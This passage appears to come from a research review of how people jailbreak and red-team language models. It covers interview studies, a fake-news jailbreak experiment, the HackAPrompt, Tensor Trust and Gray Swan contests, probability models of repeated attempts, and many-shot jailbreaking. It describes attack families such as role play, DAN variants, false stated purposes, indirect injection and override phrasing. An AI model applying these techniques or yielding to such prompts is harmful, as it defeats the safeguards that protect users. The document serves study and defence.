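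Participants could not see whether the restrictions came from a separate layer or from the model's weights. One described them as an ethics layer that the developers had put on top of the model, then corrected himself and said they had "baked" it in. The difference matters because an attacker who gets past a separate layer meets no further resistance, whereas a tendency in the weights can reappear at any point in the answer.

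Some people did more than try prompts at random. One participant wrote as if for a diligent person with a high-school education who could not ask questions. He then looked for faults in the output and traced each one back to the part of the prompt that might have caused it. Others tested attacks against a system prompt they had written themselves, which contained a secret the model was supposed to keep. Because they knew the secret, they could tell a real leak from an invented one, which is impossible when the system prompt belongs to a company. Another participant described people who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and conclude that the model is 12% toxic. This does measure a rate, but only for that one prompt.

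A single attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, and participants saw approaches stop working from week to week during the study. Inie and colleagues sorted participants' accounts into 35 techniques and 12 broader strategies, which fall into families such as persuasion, fiction and changes of language or format. The techniques went out of date sooner than the strategies. This is about what one would expect from people working without a theory, who can't deduce a replacement when a prompt fails but know roughly where to look for one. One participant predicted that prompts exploiting real uncertainty about what is appropriate would outlast direct orders to ignore the rules. Another, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, could not recall his group ever failing.

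### Motives and credit

Most participants attacked models in their own time, for fun. When the researchers asked about purpose, one person replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" One participant described a "trance state of trial and error" in which he spent an hour or two on something he had not meant to start. Another wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, from J. R. R. Tolkien's books, and Drax, from the Marvel films. He got a story in which the two sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged, and he liked it better than the fight he had wanted.

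Many were also worried. One participant wanted to show that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not have his models under control, and that they would "break down immediately" when faced with a clever opponent. Several were less concerned about the offensive remarks the press liked to report than about misinformation, automated hacking and products built on models that anyone could redirect. One of them had explained such a weakness to someone who showed him a website for illustrated children's stories, and the site was soon producing pictures of beheadings.

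Money and attention also motivated some participants. Some had jobs in red teaming or security research, and one said he wanted somebody to hire him to do this. Another had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

Hobbyists usually stopped searching when the output was good enough, which for many of them meant funny or surprising enough to post, so a prompt that worked once could satisfy them. Professionals were looking for faults that someone would have to repair, so they had more reason to care whether a result would happen again.

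Participants were careful to credit others. One, who had written a widely read blog post on jailbreaks, insisted that he had only gathered other people's examples and commented on them. The participant who talked about potions estimated that perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were involved, passing an idea around and varying it "exactly like improv". He was probably describing his own circle, since hundreds of accounts shared jailbreaks over the following year. The same kind of borrowing produced the successive versions of DAN, and even a professional red team relied on it. Its members had begun with a methodical framework from academic research, but when faced with systems that output text, they started over and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing".

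Few people kept good records, and many thought they should be more disciplined. Their notes were scattered across documents, phone apps and screenshots, so most failed attempts were lost. Someone who copied a prompt from a screenshot could see that it had worked at least once, but not how many times its author had tried it.

The study has other limits. At least 24 of the 28 participants were men. The researchers approached 12 people who were not, and only four agreed to an interview. They suggest that men's greater interest in tinkering with technology may explain part of the imbalance, but they did not test this. The evidence on participants' motives is self-reported, although the live demonstrations give some check on their accounts of their methods. One interviewee, Jonathan Stray, joined the project as an author and helped label the other interviews. He knew the subject well, but his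 involvement makes the analysis less independent of the people it describes. The study also does not cover people who kept their prompts private, as some Discord users did.

### Ninety-two people and one forbidden request

Inie and colleagues interviewed people who were already good at this. In *Don't Listen To Me* (USENIX Security, 2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues gave the same task to people with and without experience. They recruited 92 participants, 50 men and 42 women, through social media and word of mouth. Nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25, and all had used ChatGPT before. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose the sample so that half scored 5 or lower ("novices") and half scored 6 or higher ("experts").

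Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked, and they received a $15 gift card. They made each attempt in a new conversation so that earlier attempts could not influence the model. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write prompts, which gave four groups of 23.

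Human judges scored each response 0 for a refusal, 1 for a reply with no useful information, 2 for a general answer and 3 for a detailed answer. Yu and colleagues then calculated each participant's best score, since an attacker needs only one good answer, and their total score, which is higher for people who succeeded repeatedly.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, as did 11 of the experts, and the model refused every time. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but those also failed.

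After that, many novices worked out better approaches, such as role play and false explanations of their purpose. They had not seen an example, but the same kinds of techniques had already spread through the forums. Some presented the request as a way of protecting people, a variation Yu and colleagues had not found in their collection of 448 existing prompts. Every participant who tried this got at least one detailed story, though the researchers do not report how many people tried it.

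Forty-one of the 46 experts imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing familiar names such as DAN. (The paper gives this as 95.3%, but 41 of 46 is 89.1%.) The researchers found the novices' prompts more varied and suggest that the novices were less influenced by what they had already seen.

Experts were more likely to get a best score of 2 or 3, and their total scores were generally higher, though people could succeed without experience. Some novices got only refusals. Yu and colleagues' main conclusion is that users "often succeeded" regardless of expertise, but this is hard to quantify because they plot the distribution of scores without stating what share of novices succeeded. Part of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing which prompts were in circulation rather than from being better at finding new ones. The experiment can't separate the two, and self-ratings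 are a rough measure of either.

The task was probably easy. In a separate test of existing jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, Yu and colleagues tried six kinds of forbidden request. Misinformation had the highest success rate with every type of jailbreak, between 31% and 40%, while sexually explicit content had rates between 4% and 16%. A novice who could get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5 might have failed with a request that the model was more likely to refuse. Success with GPT-3.5 also doesn't show that a novice could jailbreak current models that have separate classifiers.

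Persistence also mattered. Participants made at least 766 failed attempts, more than eight each on average. Repetition was useful because people could read the refusals and change their approach, and because each attempt was another random draw from the model.

Participants who could use ChatGPT did not have significantly different best scores from those who could not, but with 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Some of those with access asked ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused. The researchers later automated the process, with one model rewriting the participants' failed prompts and another rating the results. Within 100 rounds per prompt, this turned 729 of the 766 failures into successes, though the result may not hold for other models or requests.

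### Testing the rules of thumb

People who search by trial and error pick up beliefs about what works, and Yu and colleagues checked a few of them. One belief was about length. Seven participants thought that more complicated prompts did better, and forum users seem to have thought so too. Shen and colleagues found a weak link between length and success that could have been due to chance. Yu and colleagues, with a larger collection, also found a weak link (a correlation of 0.21), but theirs was unlikely to be due to chance. The belief was right but not very useful, because length accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success. Longer prompts may also do better only because they contain more of whatever matters.

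To find out what does matter, the researchers took the prompt that worked best across all three models and altered one component at a time. Changing the name of its fictional chatbot made almost no difference. Forum users had put some of their effort into this part, producing many variants of DAN that differed in little except the name. Removing either of two other components cut the success rate by almost half. A forum user could have run the same test by hand, but it takes many repetitions of each version, and someone who already has a working prompt has little reason to find out which parts are unnecessary.

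A third belief, that moving gradually from a harmless request to the forbidden one works, is still unsettled. One participant suggested this approach after the experiment, and the researchers tried it and reported that it failed halfway. But one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed found that it got him further than asking directly. As a test, he was trying to get a plan for turning all matter on Earth into paper clips, a well-known thought experiment about AI. The two requests differed, and neither side reports more than a handful of trials, from which researchers can overgeneralise as easily as hobbyists can.

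### The same habits in ordinary prompting

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, observed much the same habits in people with no AI expertise who were trying to improve an ordinary chatbot that nobody had trained to resist them. Participants changed their prompts opportunistically, fixing whatever had just gone wrong, and took a single success or failure as evidence of how the chatbot would behave in general. This suggests that the habits don't come only from jailbreaking, in which people attack a system whose workings the developer conceals.

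Trial and error therefore seems to be common to prompting in general. Trying a new prompt takes seconds, while comparing prompts carefully takes an afternoon. Users have no manual showing which words will matter, and because the output is fluent text, they can easily read a reason into it. Inie and colleagues' study gives some further support, since its participants most often called their activity "prompt engineering", and several of their methods, such as giving examples or starting a fresh conversation, are ways of improving any answer. The comparison is indirect, because the studies used different people, models and tasks, and none gave the same participants both a forbidden request and a permitted one.

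Jailbreaking differs in that someone is working against the user. A person improving a recipe chatbot can keep using a good prompt until the model changes, but a jailbreaker who publishes one gives the developer a reason to make it fail. This rewards quick, disposable discoveries and makes careful study of any one prompt less worthwhile, because the prompt may stop working before anyone establishes which component matters.

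### What professionals have made systematic

Red teaming has since become a job, and two recent interview studies describe how people do it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for technology companies, universities and government projects, or worked closely with such testers. More than half had under a year's experience. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is mostly about academic research. Some of its interviews probably date from around 2024, since one participant described the field as about a year and a half old.

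At the companies, the work follows a routine. One safety researcher told Ren and colleagues that he starts the day by reading about new threats, then designs a test plan with his team, sets up an environment, simulates attacks, writes a report and sends it to the departments concerned. Hardly any of the hobbyists of 2022 kept records like that. But a routine can also narrow the search. Another participant belonged to a four-person team at a social media company whose members each monitored an assigned list of keywords, and their meetings covered only those keywords. A team organised this way will probably check known problems reliably but miss prompts that contain none of its keywords.

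Participants were also vague about whom they were protecting. They mentioned teenagers, people who are easily misled, and customers of their own platform, but few had drawn on research about actual users. Testing often took place just before release, which left little time to change the product. One red teamer recalled that managers had ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. The hobbyists studied by Inie and colleagues had no managers to stop them and could publish whatever they found.

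Of the 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automation, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones because they thought these didn't suit their practical needs. Tools that assist a person may be more welcome. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, found that AI suggestions led 11 industry practitioners to explore new directions, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely.

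Researchers have formalised the search more than any other group. Twenty of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed treated red teaming as a problem of exploring the space of possible prompts, which turns the landscape metaphor of 2022 into a research programme. The space is too large to search completely, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different prompts of only 20 tokens. Unlike a hobbyist who posts one good screenshot, researchers therefore measure how many attacks succeed, how much of the space the attacks cover and how much they differ from each other, and some also count the cost of the queries.

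The measurements still depend on choices that nobody has standardised. Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, and so adopted their creators' ideas of what is harmful. One found that a popular dataset of more than 100 harmful actions consisted largely of the same actions in different words, so a test can cover less than its size suggests. Nineteen studied single prompts, although several thought that conversations over many turns exposed weaknesses that a single prompt would miss. One machine-learning researcher said he did not much like rewriting prompts, because it contributed little to the technology. Such preferences may lead academics to neglect the kind of searching the hobbyists were best at.

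Researchers have not settled what counts as success. Participants disagreed or were unsure about whether a model that quotes the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has done something harmful. One researcher did not know how to classify questions about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Sometimes a model refuses in its first sentence and answers in its second, or it may give bomb-making instructions that would never work. One team could count those instructions as a successful attack because the model did not refuse, while another could count them as a failure because they are useless. The teams would then report different success rates even if they used the same prompts on the same model.

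Human experts could settle some of these cases, but they are expensive and hard to recruit. None of the 22 participants had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red teaming, though one said that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Volume is another obstacle. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats with the models, and his team could not have hired enough people to read them.

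## Public competitions to break a model's instructions

The organisers of public competitions log both successful and failed prompts, whereas forum users posted those that seemed to work and seldom mentioned the failures. HackAPrompt, held in 2023, recorded about 517,000 failed attempts, compared with the 766 that Yu and colleagues collected from their 92 participants. Records on this scale show how often attempts succeed and help to distinguish the effects of learning from those of making many attempts.

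### Three contests

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with ten challenges. Each was a set of instructions for an ordinary application, such as a translation bot, with a gap for the participant's text. The participant had to make the model print either the phrase "I have been PWNED" or a secret key hidden in the instructions. Both outputs were harmless, and software could check for them. Some challenges rejected inputs that contained words such as "PWNED", and another put a backslash before every character the participant typed. Participants could choose GPT-3, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) or FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model from Google.

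More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for $37,500 in prizes, alone or in teams of up to four. They could test prompts in an online playground before submitting them. The playground recorded 560,161 attempts, of which 43,295 (7.7%) succeeded. Of the prompts formally submitted, 83.2% succeeded, mostly because people submitted prompts they had already seen work. Participants solved nine of the ten challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have had no solution.

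*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which players write the defences as well as the attacks. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by a language model, and writes instructions telling the model to answer "access granted" only to a secret code. Other players see neither the instructions nor the code. They submit a text, which the game inserts between the defender's opening and closing instructions, and they steal part of the balance if the model grants access. Some attacks make the model say "access granted" directly, while others get it to reveal the code, which the attacker then uses.

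The first release of the game's data contained 126,808 attacks. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a longer log, from June 2023 to February 2024, in which 3,244 players made 415,644 attacks on each other, 7.9% of which succeeded. Each player in the log has a number and each attack has a time, so researchers can see what a player tried next. They can't do this with HackAPrompt's playground data, which are anonymous.

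*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios without knowing which model they faced. The models acted as agents, meaning they could use tools such as email or a database, which the contest simulated. In one scenario, the agent worked as a medical clerk, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's records. Participants could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. An automated judge gave quick verdicts, which participants could appeal to human experts. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for $171,800 in prizes.

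| | HackAPrompt | Tensor Trust | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023 | June 2023 to February 2024 | March to April 2025 |
| Participants | over 2,800 | 3,244 attackers | almost 2,000 |
| Goal | a set phrase or hidden key | the words "access granted" | breaking an agent's policy |
| Attempts | 560,161 | 415,644 | about 1,800,000 |
| Successes | 43,295 | about 33,000 | over 62,000 |
| Successes per attempt | 7.7% | 7.9% | about 3.4% |

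The tasks also differed in 2025, so the lower rate that year does not prove that models had become harder to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a success rate of 12.7%, but this is the share of user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Indirect attacks, planted in documents or web pages, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Attacks eventually succeeded against every model in every kind of task it faced.

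All the models in these contests are now old. Gray Swan has kept running competitions on indirect prompt injection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, lists six rounds between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026.

### Attacks that worked on several models

Gray Swan's researchers took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that beat the more resistant models usually also worked on weaker ones. Models from the same developer tended to fail against the same attacks, which suggests they shared weaknesses. One reusable text succeeded on between 45% and 58% of the target behaviours on three of Google's Gemini models, and on 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. Most attacks were much more specific.

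The researchers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per behaviour, the models violated their policies on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, the share was close to 100% for most models, including the two new ones. These figures measure how well proven attacks carry over, but they are a weaker guide to a newcomer's chances because the researchers had already excluded failed attacks.

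Attacks from Tensor Trust transferred less consistently to commercial chatbots. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks that had already shown some promise and used them to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard for a joke about Kim Jong Un, in ten phrasings. One attack reliably got the joke from all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Getting seriously dangerous content took further manual work, so a text that overrides a defender's instructions does not automatically override a model's trained refusals.

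HackAPrompt participants wrote different prompts for each of the three models, so the similar success rates, between 7% and 8%, aren't evidence that prompts transfer from one model to another.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. All N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

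If a prompt-writer's attempts each have a one in a thousand chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts in an evening has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^20), and will probably conclude that the model is secure. Fifty such people make 1,000 attempts between them, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). It takes about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%.

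Sharing results also gives more people a working prompt for the same number of tries. If the fifty people keep their results to themselves, on average one of them ends up with a working prompt. If they post what they find and it works for everyone, there is a 63% chance that all fifty have one, so the average rises to about 32. A developer who tests a model with a small team can therefore see no failures in a week and read about one on a forum the day after release.

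Players of Tensor Trust shared their attacks involuntarily, because each player could read and copy the full text of every attack on their own account. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that texts a player had received before first using them succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts the player was the first to use. If tries were independent, a player would need four received texts for an even chance of at least one success, or 17 texts they were the first to use. Received texts made up 8.9% of the attacks in this analysis and 23.2% of the successes.

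Players passed on successful texts far more often than failures, so the received texts they chose to use had already been selected for success. The gap therefore does not mean that copying made anyone more skilful. Copying also could not replace writing new texts, which still accounted for 48.1% of the successes.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula assumes that tries are independent, but people often try small variations on one idea. If a thousand tries come in groups of ten near-copies that succeed or fail together, they count as a hundred independent tries, and the chance of success falls from 63% to about 10%. Such repetition is common. The Tensor Trust log contains 563,349 attack records, including players' tests on their own accounts, but only 271,378 distinct texts, in 121,226 families of near-copies. Running the same prompt again at temperature 0 barely raises the chance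 of success.

The probability p also changes when somebody patches the target. If a patch cuts p from 0.001 to 0.0002 halfway through the thousand tries, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 45%.

Tensor Trust shows how much changing a defence can help. Of the breached players who returned within a week, 78% changed their defence. In 218 cases, the same family of attacks hit an account both before and after the change, and its success rate fell from 54% to 24%. Against other players, the rate barely changed, from 30% to 28%. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since owners decided when to make changes and attackers decided whether to come back, but the comparison with other accounts makes it unlikely that the attacks had become less effective in general. A company's patch has a wider effect because it changes the target for everyone at once.

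Finally, p differs between requests. Imagine a large set of requests whose success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A request with chance p is still unsolved after N tries with probability (1 − p)^N, and averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

The unsolved share then falls much more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance.

| Tries per request | Unsolved if p is always 0.5 | Unsolved if p is spread evenly |
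|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | practically none | 1% |
| 999 | practically none | 0.1% |

The average chance of success on the first try is 50% in both columns. In the last column, the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, so each further try is less likely to succeed. After N failures, the chance that the next try succeeds is 1/(N + 2), or 1% after 98 failures. In that case, a long run of failures is a good reason to move to a different request.

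No contest has shown that requests' chances of success per attempt are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Many requests could have chances near zero, or none could. HackAPrompt seems to have included at least one very hard request, since participants solved nine of its challenges within days but never solved the tenth. In the Gray Swan contest, participants solved all 968 combinations of model and scenario, making an average of about 1,860 attempts at each. If the attempts had been divided equally, an even spread would predict about 0.5 unsolved combinations, so the result is consistent with an even spread but doesn't confirm it.

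### Why people search by trial

Someone who uses a chatbot cannot see its weights or the probabilities of the words it did not produce. With those probabilities, a tester could see after one run that a new wording had made refusal slightly less likely. A user sees only a refusal. Suppose the new wording raises the chance of success per try from 0.001 to 0.002. Twenty tries with either wording will most likely all fail, and it takes about 12,000 tries of each before the expected difference in successes is twice its standard error.

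Random outputs make this worse. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 contest prompts that worked only some of the time.

A refusal also gives little sign of how close a prompt came to working. HackAPrompt's emoji challenge posed a similar problem, and Schulhoff and colleagues think participants gave up on it because they could not make gradual progress.

The target also changes, as it did for users of the old jailbreaks in November 2023. Under these conditions it makes sense to try many prompts quickly, keep whatever works and borrow from other people. Users don't need a theory of the model to do this, which agrees with what the 2022 interviewees said about their own methods, but this doesn't mean they choose prompts at random.

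### Signs of learning

Tensor Trust players were more likely to copy an attack if it had worked on them. Within a week of receiving an attack, they used it against someone else in 10.0% of cases if it had broken their own defence, and in 0.72% if it had failed. They used comparable texts that were circulating at the time but had never reached them in only 0.03% of cases. Most players who copied successful attacks were already attacking often, and hardly anyone started attacking because of an attack they had received.

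Players also distinguished successful attacks from near-misses, in which the model began its reply with "access granted" but added more words. The game counted these as failures. Players rarely reused the text of a near-miss unchanged, but they were about as likely to go on to use a related text as they were after a success, so they probably saw a near-miss as an idea worth developing.

After 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke into the account within an hour, almost always with a different text (the original text worked in only 22 of 5,573 cases). The attackers had evidently read the reply and changed their approach. Persistence may explain some of this, because a player who keeps attacking one account is more likely both to come close and to get in eventually, but blind repetition would not have produced so many changes of text.

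About a quarter of all the attack records are experiments that players ran on their own defence or in a practice area, where they had nothing to steal. Over the first nine weeks, the community moved from plain requests to a role-play and then to a rare token that GPT-3.5 handled badly, and each approach spread from player to player. According to Toyer and colleagues, players took apart the attacks that had beaten them and combined the useful pieces with their own attacks.

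One HackAPrompt team's prompt made ChatGPT print the required phrase, but the model kept adding text, which spoiled the result. The team deduced from how the system works that it could use the limit on the model's context length to cut the answer short. Other participants' scores rose sharply once the method spread. Some of the leading teams also wrote software to test prompts in bulk and share them among members.

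People seem to have been good at recognising and improving a promising attack, but much worse at predicting which new one would work. Most new texts in Tensor Trust failed, even those by experienced players. In HackAPrompt, "please" was among the 50 most common words in prompts, although it appeared significantly less often in the successful ones.

### A crowd against an algorithm

If people found these prompts only by guessing, a computer that guesses faster should beat them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Schulhoff, the lead organiser of HackAPrompt, also helped them run an online contest with over 500 participants.

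On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%. A fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none. The automated method used a language model to rewrite promising prompts over many rounds, with feedback to choose among them. The participants found attacks that it missed, often with less information about the target.

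The contest counted a scenario as solved if any participant solved it. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance of solving a given scenario, and their efforts were independent, the chance that at least one would solve it would be 99.3%. The result therefore shows that a varied crowd can find what one automated search does not, but it doesn't show that a typical participant searches better than the algorithm. A fair comparison between a participant and the algorithm would have to give both the same number of attempts.

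Nasr and colleagues also report that even attacks calculated directly from a model's weights were unreliable, because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. They recommend methods that work on the text itself. Lack of access to the weights is therefore only part of the reason users resort to trial and error.

### What the rules reward

Contest organisers decide which outputs participants try to produce. A set phrase such as "access granted" is easy to check and safe to publish, but the model has not been trained to avoid printing it. Attacks that produce the phrase show that a user's text can override a developer's instructions in the context. They are much weaker evidence about whether it can override a refusal the model learned in post-training, and Toyer and colleagues' difficulties with dangerous requests suggest that this is harder.

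Scoring rules also affect which prompts participants try. HackAPrompt deducted points for every token, so participants first wrote longer prompts and then shortened them as the deadline approached, whereas forum users had no reason to shorten theirs. It also doubled the score for beating ChatGPT and offered a separate prize for FLAN-T5. GPT-3 received only 10% of the attempts, although it was the playground's default model. In Tensor Trust, leading players kept using the same attacks on weak accounts until the designers restricted what they could type there, for example by banning vowels. Gray Swan paid for the total number of successes and for speed, which probably encouraged people to reuse one working text wherever they could.

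Even the wording of the task can change the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five sets of instructions for human testers, including some from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They then gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model. Across five target models, the attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them.

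The attackers in this experiment were models, and people may respond differently. The examples and definitions also came with particular sets of instructions, so other features of those five texts could explain part of the difference. The evidence on the choice of harm is stronger, because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied which harm they named. Naming a different kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching the target model (1.31). When a contest turns up few failures of some kind, the organisers may not have asked for them, or may have asked in a way that made them hard to find.

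## Experiments that vary how many examples a model reads

Any two prompts in a contest's records differ in many ways, so researchers can seldom tell from the records which property of the context changed the model's behaviour. Some instead increase only the number of examples of a behaviour in the context and measure how often the model continues that behaviour. Context windows much longer than GPT-3's have made this practical.

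### Harmless tasks

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave models hundreds or thousands of examples of a task instead of a handful. Performance improved on a variety of tasks, and *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) attributes the improvement to the examples counteracting biases from pretraining.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's accuracy can improve when it reads more examples. The paper tested a version of Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, that could read 80,000 tokens. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five sorting tasks, one of which was to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, such as lost or stolen cards. Stronger models had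 less to gain. On a task with 151 categories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved at first but levelled off early in a range that went up to 3,000 examples. Part of their improvement came from learning which category names they could use.

The benefit also depends on the task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that more examples helped with classification and summarisation but made no consistent difference to translation and reasoning.

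Bertsch and colleagues think the models mostly look up examples that resemble the new question. With a single example, picking a similar one instead of a random one raised accuracy on the bank task by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the advantage was only 4.9 points, since a random selection of that size is likely to contain something similar. They also had the model process the examples in small blocks, so that distant examples could not affect each other, and accuracy hardly fell. On tasks like these, more examples may help because they are more likely to include a useful one.

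### Examples that contradict training

A stricter test uses examples that contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose every favourable film review in the context is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that relies on pretraining will still label new reviews correctly, while one that follows the examples will get most of them wrong and score worse than random guessing.

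Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels on a growing share of the examples in the prompt. The accuracy of small models fell only slightly, while that of the largest fell well below chance, so the largest models had learned the reversed labels. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell to chance but no lower, even when every label was reversed.

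*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes from a similar test that small models cannot reverse their labels. On two collections of film reviews, 51.6% and 52.6% of the answers matched the reversed labels, about what guessing would produce. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

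A small model can learn reversed labels in at least one case. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) used a task from Agarwal and colleagues in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news swap meanings. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, learned to follow the new meanings, but it needed many more examples than for other behaviours in the study. Some of the failures in small models may therefore be due to too few examples, although the tasks and models differ too much to settle this.

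### Examples of restricted behaviour

In *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the trend also holds for behaviour that developers have trained models to avoid. The model became more likely to continue the behaviour as the context included more examples of it, and the increase followed a power law, the same kind of curve that describes learning from harmless examples. Further training against the behaviour mainly raised the number of examples needed to produce it and did not remove the trend.

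In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. They tested both versions on a collection of harmful requests, three personality questionnaires and some ordinary reasoning tasks. Post-training made the unwanted behaviours less likely at the start, but both versions showed them after enough examples.

To test whether more training could work under controlled conditions, Arora and colleagues trained toy models on artificial text from five known sources, then on text from only one of them. A little of this extra training made the models much less likely to treat a text as coming from one of the other sources, but left what they had learned about those sources largely intact. With enough extra training, examples no longer brought the other sources back, and the amount required grew with the size of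 the model. Arora and colleagues suggest that the post-training of real models may be too small compared with their pretraining.

### Weighing hypotheses about the text

One explanation of these curves uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, so predicting the next word well depends on the kind of text and who is writing it. On the Bayesian account, the model acts as if it were weighing hypotheses about this, such as whether the answers in the context come from a careful assistant or a character with no scruples. Post-training makes the careful assistant far more probable at the start, and each example then raises the probability of whichever hypothesis better predicts it.

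For two hypotheses, the rule is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence

The prior odds compare the hypotheses before the model reads any examples, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The evidence is the probability of the examples under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so if the examples are independent, their contributions to the log odds add.

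If the prior odds of the unscrupulous character are 1 to 10,000 and each example doubles them, the odds reach 8,192 to 10,000 after 13 examples, and the fourteenth makes the character the more probable hypothesis. If further training cuts the prior odds tenfold, to 1 to 100,000, three or four more examples make up for the training, because three doublings multiply the odds by eight and four multiply them by sixteen.

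| Examples in the context | Probability of the character, prior odds 1 to 10,000 | Probability of the character, prior odds 1 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 13 | 45% | 8% |
| 17 | 93% | 57% |
| 20 | 99% | 91% |

If the context is limited to 13 examples, the training in this case reduces the probability of the character from 45% to 8%, but it gives little protection against someone who can supply 20. Training would achieve more if it reduced the weight of each example. If each example multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, it would take 97 examples to bring starting odds of 1 to 10,000 up to even. The results of Anil and Arora suggest that the post-training they studied mostly changed the prior odds.

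The table also shows that steady growth in the evidence can look like a sudden change in behaviour. Each example multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the first ten raise the probability by only nine percentage points and the next seven raise it by 84. A tester who stopped at ten examples would see an occasional lapse and could easily conclude that the model was fairly safe.

### A formula for the sudden shift

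Bigelow and colleagues turned the account into a formula that they could test. They varied the number of examples and also used activation steering, a technique that adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. Someone with only a chat window cannot do this. Their hypothesis was that steering changes the prior odds while examples supply evidence, so that the two effects add up:

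log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The other four come from fitting the formula to the model's answers: b is the starting log odds, a is the effect of steering, γ is the weight of the examples, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. If α is zero, every example counts equally, as in the worked example above.

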